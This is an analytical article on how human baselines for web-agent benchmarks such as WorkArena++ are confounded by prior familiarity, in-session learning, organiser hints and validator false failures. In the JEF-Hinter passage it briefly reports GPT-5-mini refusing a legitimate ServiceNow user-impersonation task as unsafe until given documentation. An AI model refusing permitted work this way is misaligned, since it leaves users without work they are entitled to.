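# Confounds in Human Baselines for Web Agent Benchmarks: Learning Effects, Misleading Interfaces and False Failures

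## How people and AI agents are compared on web tasks

A web agent is a program built on a large language model that carries out tasks in a web browser. A user gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as to order six laptops from a company's internal catalogue, and the agent clicks, types and moves between pages until it finishes, gives up or runs out of steps. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic way to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Many researchers also measure how well people perform on some of the tasks. This measurement is the human baseline, and readers usually treat the gap between it and an agent's score as a measure of how much agents still have to improve.

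That reading is safe only if people and agents took the same test under the same conditions, which never quite happens in practice. People may already know the software, or learn it between their first task and their seventh. Someone in the room may warn them about a trap. The grading program may mark correct work as wrong. A confound here is a difference between the two test conditions, other than the ability being compared, that changes the measured gap.

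The human study behind the WorkArena++ benchmark is a good running example, mostly because the paper describes it in more detail than usual, including several things that went wrong.

### The tasks and the machinery around them

*WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) contains 682 office tasks on ServiceNow, a commercial platform that large companies use to handle IT tickets, hardware orders and staff records. Most of the researchers worked at ServiceNow's research arm. The benchmark extends WorkArena, whose 33 tasks were small, such as filling in one form with given values or sorting one list. Those older tasks make up level 1 (L1).

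WorkArena++ combines small steps into 341 workflows. Taking on a new employee, for instance, requires creating a user account, ordering a laptop and assigning the laptop to that user. Each workflow comes in two versions, levels L2 and L3, for a total of 682 tasks. At L2, a chat message lists the steps. At L3, the message contains little more than "please complete the following task", and the rest of the instructions are in a ticket on the opening page and an article in the company's knowledge base.

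A task about duplicate expenses shows the difference between L2 and L3. The L2 message states which module to open, which tag to filter by and what to delete. The L3 ticket refers to an article with rules to apply in order: keep the expense linked to another record, such as a change request; if that does not settle it, keep the oldest; if the dates match, keep the most expensive. The person or agent doing the L3 version must find, remember and apply these rules, then close the ticket.

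The workflows test five skills: planning under constraints, retrieving information, making decisions from data, memorising details across pages, and noticing that a request is impossible. For example, a request might involve a value in a form field that does not exist, and the correct response is to say that it cannot be done.

A task here is a template. A program uses a random seed to fill in particular names, amounts and tags, which creates a task instance. One task can produce thousands of instances, so a person who sees the same task twice may recognise the method but be unable to reuse the answer.

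A harness is the software that shows the browser to an agent or a person, passes on their actions to the website and ends the attempt. WorkArena++ uses BrowserGym. At each step, the model behind the agent receives the goal, a text outline of the page, the element currently in focus and any error from its last action. The outline is the page's accessibility tree, a list of labelled buttons, links and fields that browsers produce for assistive software such as screen readers. The model writes its reasoning and then a single action, such as a click on a numbered element. BrowserGym performs the action and sends back the new page. The prompt also includes all the model's earlier reasoning and actions from the same attempt, but nothing from earlier tasks. Boisvert and colleagues stopped each attempt after 50 steps to limit cost.

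After each attempt, a validator checks whether it succeeded. This is usually a short program that examines the site's stored data or the submitted answer. Web benchmarks need both checks because some tasks end in a change to the site (an order, a deleted record) and others end in a reply to the user. The WorkArena++ validators inspect both the open page and the database, and return 1 or 0. In the database they check the backend state, which is the data held on the website's server. This can differ from what the page displays, since a form can look complete on the screen before anything has reached the server.

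Each task also comes with an oracle, a hand-written script that solves it, offered as evidence that the task can be done. This is good evidence for the configurations on which somebody ran the script, but weaker evidence for the thousands of others. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate computer-using agents, faults WorkArena for lacking a comprehensive automated integrity check across all task configurations.

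The success rate is the share of attempts for which the validator returned 1. There is no partial credit, so a participant who creates the new employee's account and orders the laptop but forgets to assign it gets no credit for the attempt.

### Fifteen volunteers in Montreal

For the human baseline, Boisvert and colleagues recruited 15 unpaid volunteers from ServiceNow's research team and two local universities. Most had worked for the company, though nearly half described themselves as first-time users of the product. At the ServiceNow office in Montreal, they watched a 15-minute recorded talk about the parts of the interface and the testing software, then spent another 15 minutes freely exploring a real ServiceNow instance. Each person then worked alone through up to seven tasks. The organisers asked them not to discuss the tasks with each other and told them that both success and time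 would be recorded.

The wiki of ServiceNow's *WorkArena* project records the rules that participants followed. They could keep notes in an app, do sums with a calculator or a Python interpreter, and open several browser tabs. They could also close the program to take a break and resume later from the same place.

Because volunteers were scarce, the organisers drew a short curriculum of 98 task instances, 49 at L2 and 49 at L3, sampled at random across the five skills. Fifteen people with at most seven tasks each can make at most 105 attempts, or about one per instance. If the only person to try an instance fails, nobody can tell whether the task was hard, the person performed worse than usual, or the scoring was wrong. The headline score does not show this uncertainty.

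Boisvert and colleagues describe the human interface as an exact match for the one available to agents, apart from a small movable console on top with buttons for giving up and for checking whether the task was complete. Participants did work in the same BrowserGym windows, but they perceived the pages differently from the agents. People looked at a rendered page, while GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in the comparison, read a text outline. (A second version of the agent also received screenshots with numbered boxes drawn on them, but the researchers did not run that version on the human curriculum.) People also had no limit on the number of actions, while agents had 50 steps. The researchers considered 50 sufficient, and by their own count of the actions the oracle needs, it is enough for most of the tasks.

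### The scores, and a correction to one of them

People succeeded on 93.9% of instances at both L2 and L3, with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points at each level. Since the standard error of a success rate *p* over *n* independent attempts is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), these figures imply 46 successes in 49 attempts at each level. People therefore failed three times at each level, or six times in all.

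At L2, volunteers failed two attempts at decisions from data and one at memorisation. At L3, they failed one each at planning, memorisation and spotting an impossible request. With so few attempts, a single one moves a level's score by two points. The formula also treats all 49 attempts as independent, but each volunteer made several, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than 3.4.

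For GPT-4o, the text and the table of the paper disagree. The text reports "an overall 93.9% success rate for humans and 2.1% for GPT-4o". The table has 2.1% for GPT-4o at L2 and 0.0% at L3. The rows for separate skills settle the matter: on the human curriculum the agent had exactly one success, in an L2 memorisation task. One success in 98 attempts is about 1%, so 2.1% is the L2 figure and not the overall one. (One in 49 is strictly 2.0%, but a tenth of a point makes no difference here.)

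Correcting the slip widens the gap slightly. The corrected gap is 91.8 points at L2, 93.9 at L3 and about 93 with the levels pooled. The short curriculum was not unusually hard for the agent. On the larger set of 235 instances per level, which Boisvert and colleagues gave only to agents, GPT-4o solved 3.0% at L2 and none at L3.

These scores are from mid-2024, for a model that is now several generations old. The benchmark is still in use. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, an April 2026 paper on training small models to act as web agents, includes results on WorkArena L1 and L2, run through BrowserGym.

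### How other benchmarks tested people

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management system. Five computer science graduate students attempted one task from each of 170 templates. They completed 133 of the 170 tasks (78.24%), taking an average of 110 seconds per task. The agents received an introduction largely identical to the students' guidelines. After reviewing recordings of the failed attempts, the researchers attributed half of the students' failures to misread requests, incomplete answers or unfinished steps.

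*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo et al., 2024) reused part of that environment for tasks that require looking at pictures. Seven college students attempted 230 tasks, again one per template, and completed 88.7%. Several of the students had helped write the benchmark, so the researchers gave nobody a task they had written themselves. This kept students from knowing the answers in advance, but those who had worked on the benchmark still had experience with the sites.

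Hsu, Yam and colleagues (2025) recruited six people with data science experience for *WebDS*, a later benchmark in that field. They showed the participants the interface and let each do one warm-up task. Participants then had up to 30 minutes per task and reached about 90%, with a reported margin of plus or minus 3 points. Hsu and colleagues do not state how many tasks people attempted, but if the margin is a standard error, it corresponds to roughly 100 attempts.

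| Study | Participants | Tasks attempted | Reported conditions | People | Best agent in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, WebArena | 5 computer science graduate students | 170 | Guidelines close to the agents' instructions | 78.24% | 14.41% |
| Koh and colleagues, VisualWebArena | 7 college students | 230 | No one received a task they had written | 88.7% | 16.4% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, WorkArena++ | 15 volunteers | 98 | 15-minute video, 15 minutes of exploration, up to 7 tasks each | 93.9% at L2 and at L3 | 2.1% at L2, 0.0% at L3 (same 98 tasks) |
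| Hsu and colleagues, WebDS | 6 people with data-science experience | Not stated | One warm-up task, up to 30 minutes per task | About 90% | 22.2% |

The benchmarks differ in their participants' backgrounds, how much practice the participants had, and how strict the validators are, and each of these affects the human score. The column for people is therefore not a sound basis for ranking the benchmarks by difficulty or concluding that WebArena is the hardest.

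The scores in the last two columns also do not always cover the same tasks. In WorkArena++, GPT-4o ran on the same 98 instances as the volunteers. In WebArena, the students did 170 tasks and the agents did all 812. The students had only one task per template, so templates with many variants weighed more heavily in the agents' average than in the students'. VisualWebArena has the same arrangement, with 230 tasks for people and 910 for agents. In WebDS, people worked only on tasks with a reference answer, whereas the agents' overall score also covers open-ended ones. Nothing suggests that these mismatches produced the very large gaps in the table, but they are a source of error of a few points that one can easily remove by rescoring the agent on the tasks that people attempted.

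A difference of a few points mattered little in 2023, when the students led the best WebArena agent by almost 64 points. By October 2025, *Surfer 2* (2025) had reached 69.6% on WebArena, less than nine points below the students. On *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark from November 2026, the best agents complete 62.3% of tasks within 50 steps. The agent scores in the table are long out of date, but no newer human scores have replaced the ones shown, and people still quote them as the level to beat.

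### An equation for the measured gap

Writing the measured gap as a sum makes it easier to track whether each confound raises or lowers it. All the terms are in percentage points of success rate.

> observed gap = (first-exposure human ability − agent ability) + human learning gain + help given only to people − (human false failures − agent false failures)

The equation above is the difference between the two recorded scores. The human score is what people could do on first exposure, plus their gains from learning during the session, plus their gains from help, minus their correct work that was recorded as failure. The agent's score is its ability minus its own correct work that was recorded as failure.

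In a hypothetical example, people can do 80% of the tasks on first exposure and an agent can do 60%, a real difference of 20 points. Learning during the session adds 6 points to the human score, and a hint from the organisers adds 3. False failures lower the human score by 4 points and the agent's by 2. The recorded scores are then 85% and 58%, a gap of 27 points, 7 of which don't reflect a difference in ability.

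**First-exposure human ability** is the share of tasks that people would carry out correctly, without help, if each task were the first scored one they met. It includes whatever they already knew when scoring began, whether from years at the company or from half an hour of training. The equation counts this knowledge, called product familiarity, as part of human ability, just as it counts anything a model learned from public ServiceNow documentation as part of agent ability. The first bracket therefore compares particular people with a particular model, and recruiting different people changes its value even if every other term is zero.

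**Human learning gain** has a plus sign because people who improve during the session score higher than they would have on first exposure, while the agent starts every task afresh. Boisvert and colleagues noticed their participants becoming more efficient as they worked. The term is the average gain over the whole session, so it is smaller than the gain by the end. If the gain rises steadily from 0 on the first task to 12 points on the seventh, the term is 6 points. It can be negative if people tire faster than they learn.

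**Help given only to people** has a plus sign for the same reason. Help means assistance during the scored tasks, such as the announcement that the WorkArena++ organisers made after several participants had left a ticket unsaved. It counts only to the extent that it changes results, so a hint about a step that everyone already gets right adds nothing. Help given only to an agent gets a minus sign.

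A **false failure** is an attempt recorded as failed although the person or agent did the relevant steps correctly. A confusing interface can cause one by hiding a further step, so the required backend state is never reached. A faulty validator can also cause one by rejecting a completed task. False failures lower the score of whichever group they affect, so the gap between human and agent scores looks smaller when they occur among people and larger when they occur among agents. Only the difference between these two effects changes the measured gap.

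A validator that wrongly rejects the same share of correct work from people and agents still shrinks the measured gap between them, unless both complete about equally many tasks. The side that completes more tasks loses more points. Suppose the validator wrongly rejects one completed task in twenty. People who complete 96% of the tasks lose 4.8 points, while an agent that completes 2% loses 0.1, so the measured gap falls from 94 points to 89.3. An agent that completes no tasks, as GPT-4o did at L3 if its score of zero is correct, loses no points from this fault.

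The equation leaves out false successes, in which a validator accepts incorrect work. These errors would raise any score they affected, and a benchmark known to have many of them would need another pair of terms.

### Why the terms stop adding up near 100%

The sum counts each confound as a fixed number of points, regardless of the others. This is reasonable for success rates in the middle of the scale but not near the top, because no rate can exceed 100% and either of two advantages is often enough to make the same attempt succeed.

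Learning and hints can prevent some of the same failures, so their separate gains can't simply be added. For example, if people would complete 90% of tasks on first exposure, 96% with learning alone and 97% with a hint alone, adding the gains of 6 and 7 points would give an impossible 103%. In this example, learning prevents six in ten failures and the hint prevents seven in ten. If the hint works equally often whether or not learning would have prevented the failure, 1.2% of attempts still fail when people have both. The score is then 98.8%, a gain of 8.8 points instead of 13.

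There is no single right way to divide those 8.8 points between learning and the hint, because the split depends on which is counted first. Counting learning first attributes 6 points to learning and 2.8 to the hint, while counting the hint first attributes 7 to the hint and 1.8 to learning. A study that reports "the effect of learning" near the ceiling therefore needs to state what else was already in place.

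One standard remedy is to use odds, the ratio of successes to failures, and multiply effects instead of adding them. In the example, 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and learning multiplies those odds by about 2.7 and the hint by about 3.6. Together they give 98.9%, which is possible and close to the figure above. But odds depend on the number of failures, and WorkArena++ recorded three per level. One more or one fewer failure changes the odds by a quarter or more, so the study's score would be close to 93.9% whether participants learned a lot or very little.

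## Familiarity with the product before the test begins

People and language models both start a web benchmark with some prior knowledge. The equation above includes this knowledge in ability, so it never appears as an error. There are several kinds of prior knowledge, and they affect a baseline in different ways.

The most widely shared kind of familiarity is with web interfaces in general. Almost anyone a researcher recruits knows, for example, that a calendar icon opens a date picker. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) gave people 136 short tasks, such as choosing a date or picking from a list, in applications they had never used. They got 97.9% right, taking about 11 seconds per task.

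Product knowledge is narrower, such as knowing where to find the hardware catalogue in ServiceNow or how its list filters work. Researchers introduce it into a baseline when they recruit existing users or give participants introductory training, such as the half-hour session that the WorkArena++ volunteers received.

Knowledge of the benchmark's own tasks is a narrower kind of familiarity. Test-takers can have it because they helped build the benchmark or because a tutorial showed them the exact procedure being tested. The VisualWebArena students who had helped write tasks were given only tasks written by others, but someone who has written tasks for a site knows which pages matter and what a typical task looks like. An agent can gain similar knowledge through tuning. Boisvert and colleagues reserve random seeds 0 to 9 for evaluation and allow developers to tune agents on the others, though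 they encourage them to use a different benchmark. An agent tuned on the other seeds could have practised every workflow without seeing the evaluation answers.

### Who the WorkArena++ volunteers were

Boisvert and colleagues argue that their 15 volunteers were not mostly insiders, although 11 had worked for ServiceNow. Four of those 11 were student researchers whose work does not involve the product. Seven of the 15 volunteers (46.7%) called themselves first-time users, and 13 (86.7%) said they used the product a few times a month at most. Only four volunteers had never worked for the company, so at least three of the first-time users had, which makes employment a poor guide to familiarity in this group.

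Eight volunteers had used the product before. The published scores are broken down by level and skill but not by experience, so they do not show directly whether these eight did better. However, the totals limit how much experience could have mattered. The eight did at most seven tasks each, so they made no more than 56 of the 98 attempts, and first-time users made at least 42. Even if first-time users were responsible for all six failures, they succeeded on at least 86% of their attempts (36 of 42). Earlier use of the product therefore can't explain much of a gap of more than 90 points.

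This limit applies only to earlier use of the product. The first-time users had also just received half an hour of training, and they came from a research team or a university. Half the volunteers had advanced degrees. Boisvert and colleagues reply that no task needs skills from an advanced degree. That is easy to accept for filling in forms, but less obvious for finding the set of investments with the highest return within a fixed budget.

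They also argue that the training taught volunteers nothing about how to solve the tasks. They accept that volunteers learned to use the interface while exploring, but suggest that an agent might learn the same skill through fine-tuning. The agents in the study had no such opportunity. Their prompt contained one generic example of how to format an answer, but no worked task.

### People with no introduction at all

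Newcomers without training can do much worse. Besides the short tasks, Cristescu and colleagues set 90 complex ones, some in imitations of commercial products such as Salesforce, SAP and Workday. People who had never used these applications received only the task instructions, and their reported accuracy was 61.2%.

Cristescu and colleagues list three causes other than unfamiliarity for the fall from 97.9% to 61.2%: intricate instructions, answers that people had to type in a strict data format, and long sequences in which one slip spoiled the whole attempt. Their breakdown of the scores suggests that these mattered a good deal. People scored 53.3% on the "copy-paste" tasks, which mostly involve collecting data or moving it between tables and forms, and between 50% and 62.5% on the imitations of Salesforce, SAP, Workday and the expense system Concur. If not knowing the commercial products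 had been the main difficulty, people would probably have done better on the copy-paste tasks.

The 61.2% is also a little high, because it is the plain average of seven groups of tasks and people completed one group, on a project-planning board, without a mistake. The other six average about 55%.

Cristescu and colleagues call 61.2% "a realistic ceiling for current AI systems". This seems wrong because a regular user of the same software would probably score higher, and an agent can know more about a product than someone who has never seen it.

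### A tutorial against no tutorial

*VideoWebArena*, by Jang, Li and colleagues (2024), provides the most direct measurement of preparation on web tasks. They recorded 74 tutorial videos, averaging about three minutes, that show how to do tasks from WebArena and VisualWebArena. For the human comparison, they chose one task per video. Two authors who had not made the video each attempted the task, one after watching the video and the other without watching it, and a third author checked the results.

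| Tasks | People, no tutorial | People, tutorial | GPT-4o, no tutorial | GPT-4o, tutorial summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 82.6% (12.0 steps) | 93.1% (6.1 steps) | 14.9% | 13.8% |
| VisualWebArena | 72.7% (12.4 steps) | 88.6% (8.2 steps) | 19.8% | 11.6% |

Success rates were 10.5 percentage points higher with the tutorial on WebArena tasks and 15.9 points higher on VisualWebArena tasks. These are large effects for a few minutes of video, but they are based on few attempts. The VisualWebArena percentages imply 44 tasks, the only total up to 74 that fits both, with 32 successes without the tutorial and 39 with it. That leaves about 30 WebArena tasks, where the difference is about three successes. Across all 74 tasks, the success rate was about 14 points higher with the tutorial, with a standard error of about 6 points if every attempt is treated as independent.

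The attempts are not really independent, because only three people made them, and on any given task different people made the attempts with and without the tutorial. Suppose one of the three is careful and succeeds 95% of the time with or without a video, while another succeeds 80% of the time. If the careful one usually got the video, a difference of up to 15 points would appear even though the tutorial did nothing. Alternating the roles would cancel this, since each person would then do about 25 tasks with a video and 25 without. Jang and colleagues do not describe how they assigned the roles. They attribute many of the failures to carelessness and misinterpretation, which vary from person to person.

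On WebArena tasks, people who had watched the video needed about half as many steps as those who hadn't. Being careful may reduce a person's mistakes, but it wouldn't obviously halve the steps they need. The tutorials therefore probably helped, though three people are too few to show by how much. Even if the three had alternated roles, the results would only show how tutorials affected them.

The comparison also measures more than product familiarity, because each video demonstrated the procedure needed for the task and so taught participants about the benchmark's tasks as well as the site. Since the participants had built the benchmark, even the person without the video was hardly a newcomer. A real novice might gain more from a tutorial, or less if the video assumes some experience.

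A written summary of the tutorial lowered GPT-4o's success rate, and a version given still frames and a transcript did even worse, at 9.9% and 9.5%. Jang and colleagues found that the longer prompt led the model to ignore instructions, such as by returning several actions when it was allowed one. Tutorials can help people while hurting the model's performance. On WebArena tasks, the gap between people and GPT-4o was about 68 points without tutorials and 79 with them, although GPT-4o did not necessarily run on the same tasks as the people.

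### Are language models first-time users?

Boisvert and colleagues also argue that language models' knowledge of ServiceNow helps to balance whatever the volunteers knew. They write that language models "cannot be characterized as 'first-time users' of ServiceNow". In their tests, the models showed detailed knowledge of the product's data structure, its programming interfaces and how to do certain tasks. This knowledge probably came from public documentation and support forums in the training data.

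The argument holds only if models know the product and that knowledge helps them on these tasks about as much as what the volunteers had learned helped them.

There is fair evidence for the first, although it varies by product. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) let an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 keep notes from one task to the next. The agent typed commands and sent requests to each product's programming interface, so it never used the screens. It wrote 2 files of notes for GitLab, a code-hosting product, 11 for ServiceNow, and 25 for ERPNext, a less common business system. However, the ERPNext benchmark has more types of task. The agent wrote roughly one file for every three types of task on both ServiceNow and ERPNext, and about one for every fourteen on GitLab.

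Bechard and colleagues infer from the small number of GitLab notes that the model already knew that product well. The gains in success rate from note-keeping fit this explanation, at 1.6 points on GitLab, 3.4 on ServiceNow and 5.3 on ERPNext, but the agent went through the tasks only once and in one order, so the exact sizes mean little. The notes are more informative than these figures, and mostly record pitfalls and which on-screen label corresponds to which field in the interface. The model still had to learn such things in 2026, even though it knew a lot about ServiceNow.

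Knowing the documentation may not be as good as having used the screens. Nekoei, Jaiswal and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *JEF-Hinter*, using agents that work in the browser on WorkArena's small L1 tasks. GPT-5-mini succeeded on 61% of the tasks alone, 64% with relevant pages from ServiceNow's official documentation (about 61,000 pages in total), and 68% with short hints that a separate model run had drawn from earlier attempts at the tasks. The smaller GPT-5-nano scored 41%, 44% and 48%. The standard error on these figures is about one point.

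The documentation may have helped only a little because the model had already learned most of it, as Boisvert and colleagues suppose, or because it lacked the information the agent needed. Nekoei and colleagues found support for the second explanation, since the pages rarely explained how to click, scroll or fill in a form. The documentation helped most clearly on a task that requires impersonating another user, a legitimate feature for ServiceNow administrators. GPT-5-mini often refused the task because it treated impersonation as unsafe, until the documentation made clear what the feature was for.

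One of the hints from experience told the agent to look for a page through the "All" menu of the navigation panel instead of the search bar at the top, and to wait for the menu to fill before clicking. A person learns this within minutes of using the product, and nobody would think to write it in a manual. *GUI Knowledge Bench*, a 2025 benchmark that quizzed models on 292 applications, found a similar divide. Models generally know what individual buttons and fields do, but lack knowledge of system states, interaction conventions and how to tell when a task is finished.

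The hints behind the 68% include knowledge of the benchmark as well as of the product, because they came from attempts at the same tasks with other names and values. But when Nekoei and colleagues gave the agent only hints from other tasks, it still did clearly better than with none. At least part of the benefit must come from knowing ServiceNow's screens.

Unfamiliarity with the product may explain some of the errors that Boisvert and colleagues report, although they would answer that their agents failed mostly at planning and reasoning, which a little practice with the screens would not have fixed. The agents tried to click imaginary buttons that would have created the required filter in one step, failed to open tabs that hid the information they needed, and tried to change locked values in tickets. These could be failures of planning, but they are also what one would expect from someone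 who had read about the software and never opened it.

Still, the effect is far too small to explain the 2024 result. Suppose a workflow has five small steps and an agent succeeds on each independently at the rates Nekoei and colleagues measured. At 61% per step it completes about 8% of workflows, and at 68% about 15%. Practice nearly doubles the score but leaves it far below 93.9%. The reply is therefore right that models have knowledge of their own, but no measurement shows that this cancels out people's knowledge, and the two are too different to assume that it does.

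This matters more for current agents. Bechard and colleagues' web agents succeeded between 62.1% and 77.6% of the time on 330 ServiceNow tasks adapted from L1, depending on the model. If a tutorial effect of 10 or 15 points carried over, it would be a large share of any remaining gap between humans and agents.

### Two ways to match preparation

If people receive training and models do not, researchers can either withhold it from people or give it to both. Studies outside web tasks have tried each approach.

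*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) gave its human participants no practice. The models were tested zero-shot, meaning that their prompts contained no worked examples, and the researchers wanted people's answers to be "as zero-shot as possible". Each participant therefore answered only one test question, and any questions used to check their suitability came afterwards so that they could not serve as practice. Under these conditions the models performed worse than people, but when the prompt contained examples, models tuned to follow instructions largely matched human behaviour.

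The paper calls its own human condition "perhaps even contrived", since people in most psychology experiments get some trials to become familiar with the task. Using this condition for web tasks would also require many more participants. To collect 98 attempts this way, the WorkArena++ study would have needed 98 volunteers instead of 15, all starting without the introductory session.

*SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of scientific experiments, tested both experts and models with and without background material. Experts answered the questions once, then answered the same questions again after reading curated background material, and the models followed a similar procedure. Each expert is compared with themselves, so this design avoids the problem in VideoWebArena, where different people did the tasks with and without the tutorial. It would not transfer directly to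 web tasks, because anyone who repeats a task has already found the right menus. A web study would need to give people different tasks before and after the tutorial, and swap the two sets of tasks for half of the participants.

Giving people and models the same materials removes only the differences that the experimenters introduced. Their backgrounds still differ. Even without a tutorial or examples in the prompt, people have spent years using websites and models have trained on a great deal of text about them.

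### Novice, regular user or expert

How much participants should know about the product beforehand depends on the purpose of the comparison. Novices are the right group for testing whether a task can be done from its instructions and the screen alone, or whether an agent would do better than a new employee on their first morning. But novices' failures may come more from the software than from the difficulty of the reasoning, and beating them does not show that an agent can replace anyone who does the work now.

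That requires a comparison with regular users. They know the menus and the usual traps, but their habits may not suit an unusual task or a test copy of the site with a different layout. To find them, researchers need to recruit by how often people use the product and for what, since working for the company that sells it is evidently a poor indicator of either.

Experts show how well the work can be done. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, recruited 24 specialists with research experience in the area of their task and paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Using the best attempt raises the baseline further. On a web task marked pass or fail, two experts who each succeed 70% of the time would give a baseline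 of 91% if their failures were independent.

A score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which of these groups produced it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, makes this point about the word "expert". It calls for researchers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any likely bias, such as drawing every expert from one research group.

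By that standard, the WorkArena++ study reports its cohort well. Boisvert and colleagues describe their tasks as workflows that "knowledge workers" routinely perform, which suggests a comparison with regular users, but only two of the 15 volunteers used the product more than a few times a month. The 93.9% is therefore mostly the score of well-educated newcomers and occasional users after half an hour of training. People who do this work every day might score higher and would almost certainly be faster.

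## Learning while the test is under way

People also learn during the test itself. Boisvert and colleagues noticed that their volunteers became more efficient as they worked through their tasks, and thought the main reason was growing familiarity with ServiceNow's interface. They did not correct for this learning effect, a change in performance caused by doing earlier tasks in the same study.

The paper does not break down time or success by whether a task was a volunteer's first, second or later, so readers cannot tell how large the learning effect was. Volunteers failed six of 98 attempts, and 15 of those attempts were somebody's first. If all six failures fell on first tasks, people succeeded on 60% of first tasks and on every later one. If none did, they succeeded on every first task and on about 93% of the rest. GPT-4o, with one success in 98, is far behind people in both cases, but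 an agent that scored 80% could have done better or much worse than people did on their first tasks.

People had no limit on the number of actions, so working more efficiently raised their scores only if it also meant fewer mistakes.

### What there was to learn

Boisvert and colleagues' explanation is that volunteers were learning details of the product, such as where the list filters are or which tabs on a form hide more fields. This knowledge helps with almost every later task, because WorkArena++ builds its workflows from the same small steps.

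Volunteers had to learn the test console too, a skill that is useless outside the study. The console also checked continuously whether the task was solved and showed the result, so people could find out whether their method had worked before they started the next task.

Volunteers can also learn a type of task. All L3 tasks follow the same pattern, from reading the ticket to closing it. A volunteer with seven tasks would meet this pattern three or four times on average, and would find the message "please complete the following task" much less puzzling the second time.

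Finally, people can learn a particular task, including its answer. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this hardly happened. Only three of the 15 volunteers had the same task twice, and each time the second version was at the other level, with different names and values. This is a good reply about particular tasks, but someone who never repeats a task can still learn the product, the console and the usual structure of an L3 task.

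### The practice curve

Psychologists have long studied how practice speeds people up. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed that a single formula, the power law of practice, describes it across many skills:

> T(n) = T(1) · n^(−a)

Here T(n) is the time a person takes on the nth attempt, and *a* is a positive number that is larger for faster learners. Suppose the first task takes 300 seconds and *a* is 0.4. The second takes 227 seconds, the fourth 172 and the seventh 138. Each doubling of the number of attempts cuts the time by 24%. The average over all seven is 191 seconds, so a study that reported only this average would understate a newcomer's time on the first task by about a third.

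Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort argued that the power law is largely a product of averaging over people, and that an exponential curve fits individuals better. On an exponential curve, a person's excess time, meaning the time above their eventual best, falls by the same fraction with every attempt. When people learn at different rates, their average excess falls by a smaller fraction each time. If one person loses half of their excess with each task and another loses a tenth, and both start with the same excess, the average falls by 30% between the first and second tasks but by only 12% between the sixth and seventh, because by then nearly all of the remaining excess belongs to the slow learner.

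Both formulas assume that improvement slows steadily. Evans, Brown and colleagues point out in *Refining the Law of Practice* that clear exceptions sometimes occur. A volunteer who discovers on the fifth task that a list can be filtered instead of scrolled might suddenly become much faster.

For a web benchmark, the choice of curve affects how much warm-up people need. On an exponential curve, a fast learner may be close to their best after a few practice tasks, whereas under a power law people keep improving indefinitely, though ever more slowly. Seven office workflows of very different lengths are unlikely to show which curve is right. On either curve, the largest gains come early, which in a seven-task session means during the scored tasks. Both formulas describe how long tasks take, and a person can become much faster while making just as many mistakes.

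### Trying the same task twice

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured both time and success in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. The paper introduced BreakingWeb, a benchmark of 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites. Each task has a normal version and one with an added complication that a competent user can get around, such as a slow server, a near-duplicate product or a false success message.

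The human study used 140 tasks, four for each combination of website and difficulty level, with five levels in all. Four main annotators between them covered both versions of every task. For each version, one annotator first made a cold attempt, knowing only the instruction. The software then reset the site, and the same person immediately made a warm attempt at the same version, whether or not the first had succeeded. This produced 560 attempts. Four more annotators repeated 35 of the 280 task versions, also cold and then warm, which added 70 attempts. All eight were research collaborators, and the main four worked only on sites they had not designed.

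The normal and altered versions of a task always went to different annotators, so that nobody could use what they learned on one version to solve the other. Each main annotator did 35 normal and 35 altered versions, so an unusually careful person would have raised both averages. VideoWebArena's comparison of people with and without tutorials may have lacked this protection.

| Version of the site | Attempt | Success rate | Median time | Median browser events |
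|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Cold | 76.4% | 75.7 seconds | 37 |
| Normal | Warm | 80.7% | 32.3 seconds | 26.5 |
| Altered | Cold | 66.4% | 82.0 seconds | 47 |
| Altered | Warm | 75.0% | 39.7 seconds | 32 |

(Browser events are things like clicks, keystrokes and scrolls.)

On the second attempt, people took less than half as long, but their success rate rose only modestly. Successes rose from 107 to 113 out of 140 on the normal sites, and from 93 to 105 on the altered ones. Yin and colleagues scored the two attempts separately instead of keeping the better one, so luck alone should not produce such a rise.

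The gain also varied widely between annotators. The two with the highest cold scores on normal sites had a combined total of one fewer success there on their warm attempts, and no net change on the altered sites. All of the improvement came from the other two, who gained seven successes on normal sites and 12 on altered ones. Some of this difference is expected, because people who score low by chance tend to do better on a repeat, and the four did not all have the same tasks. Still, the average gain of 4.3 or 8.6 points does not describe any individual annotator well. When a second person repeated the 35 task versions, the two people's warm results agreed on only 68.6% of them.

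Yin and colleagues suggest that people's strategy for recovering from problems improves most on the second attempt, because success rose by twice as many points on the altered sites as on the normal ones. But the altered sites also left more room for improvement. The second attempt removed 26% of failures on altered sites and 18% on normal ones, a smaller ratio than the twofold difference in points. And since the reset brought back the same complication in the same place, people may have remembered where it was without getting better at dealing with others.

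### Why a repeat does not measure carry-over

One BreakingWeb task is to order the best-value item among five-star home and kitchen products costing between $50 and $100. On a cold attempt, a person has to find the category, narrow the list, compare prices and check out. On the warm attempt, they may already know which product to buy and can skip most of that work. Remembering the product does not help with the next task, which might be to mark five invoice emails as read.

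The size of the time saving also suggests that people were remembering answers and routes. If the power law applied to the median times on normal sites, the fall from 75.7 to 32.3 seconds would require *a* to be about 1.2. The task would then take 7 seconds by the seventh attempt. That is hardly enough time for the pages to load and for a person to do all the clicking and typing, so a saving that large can only happen once.

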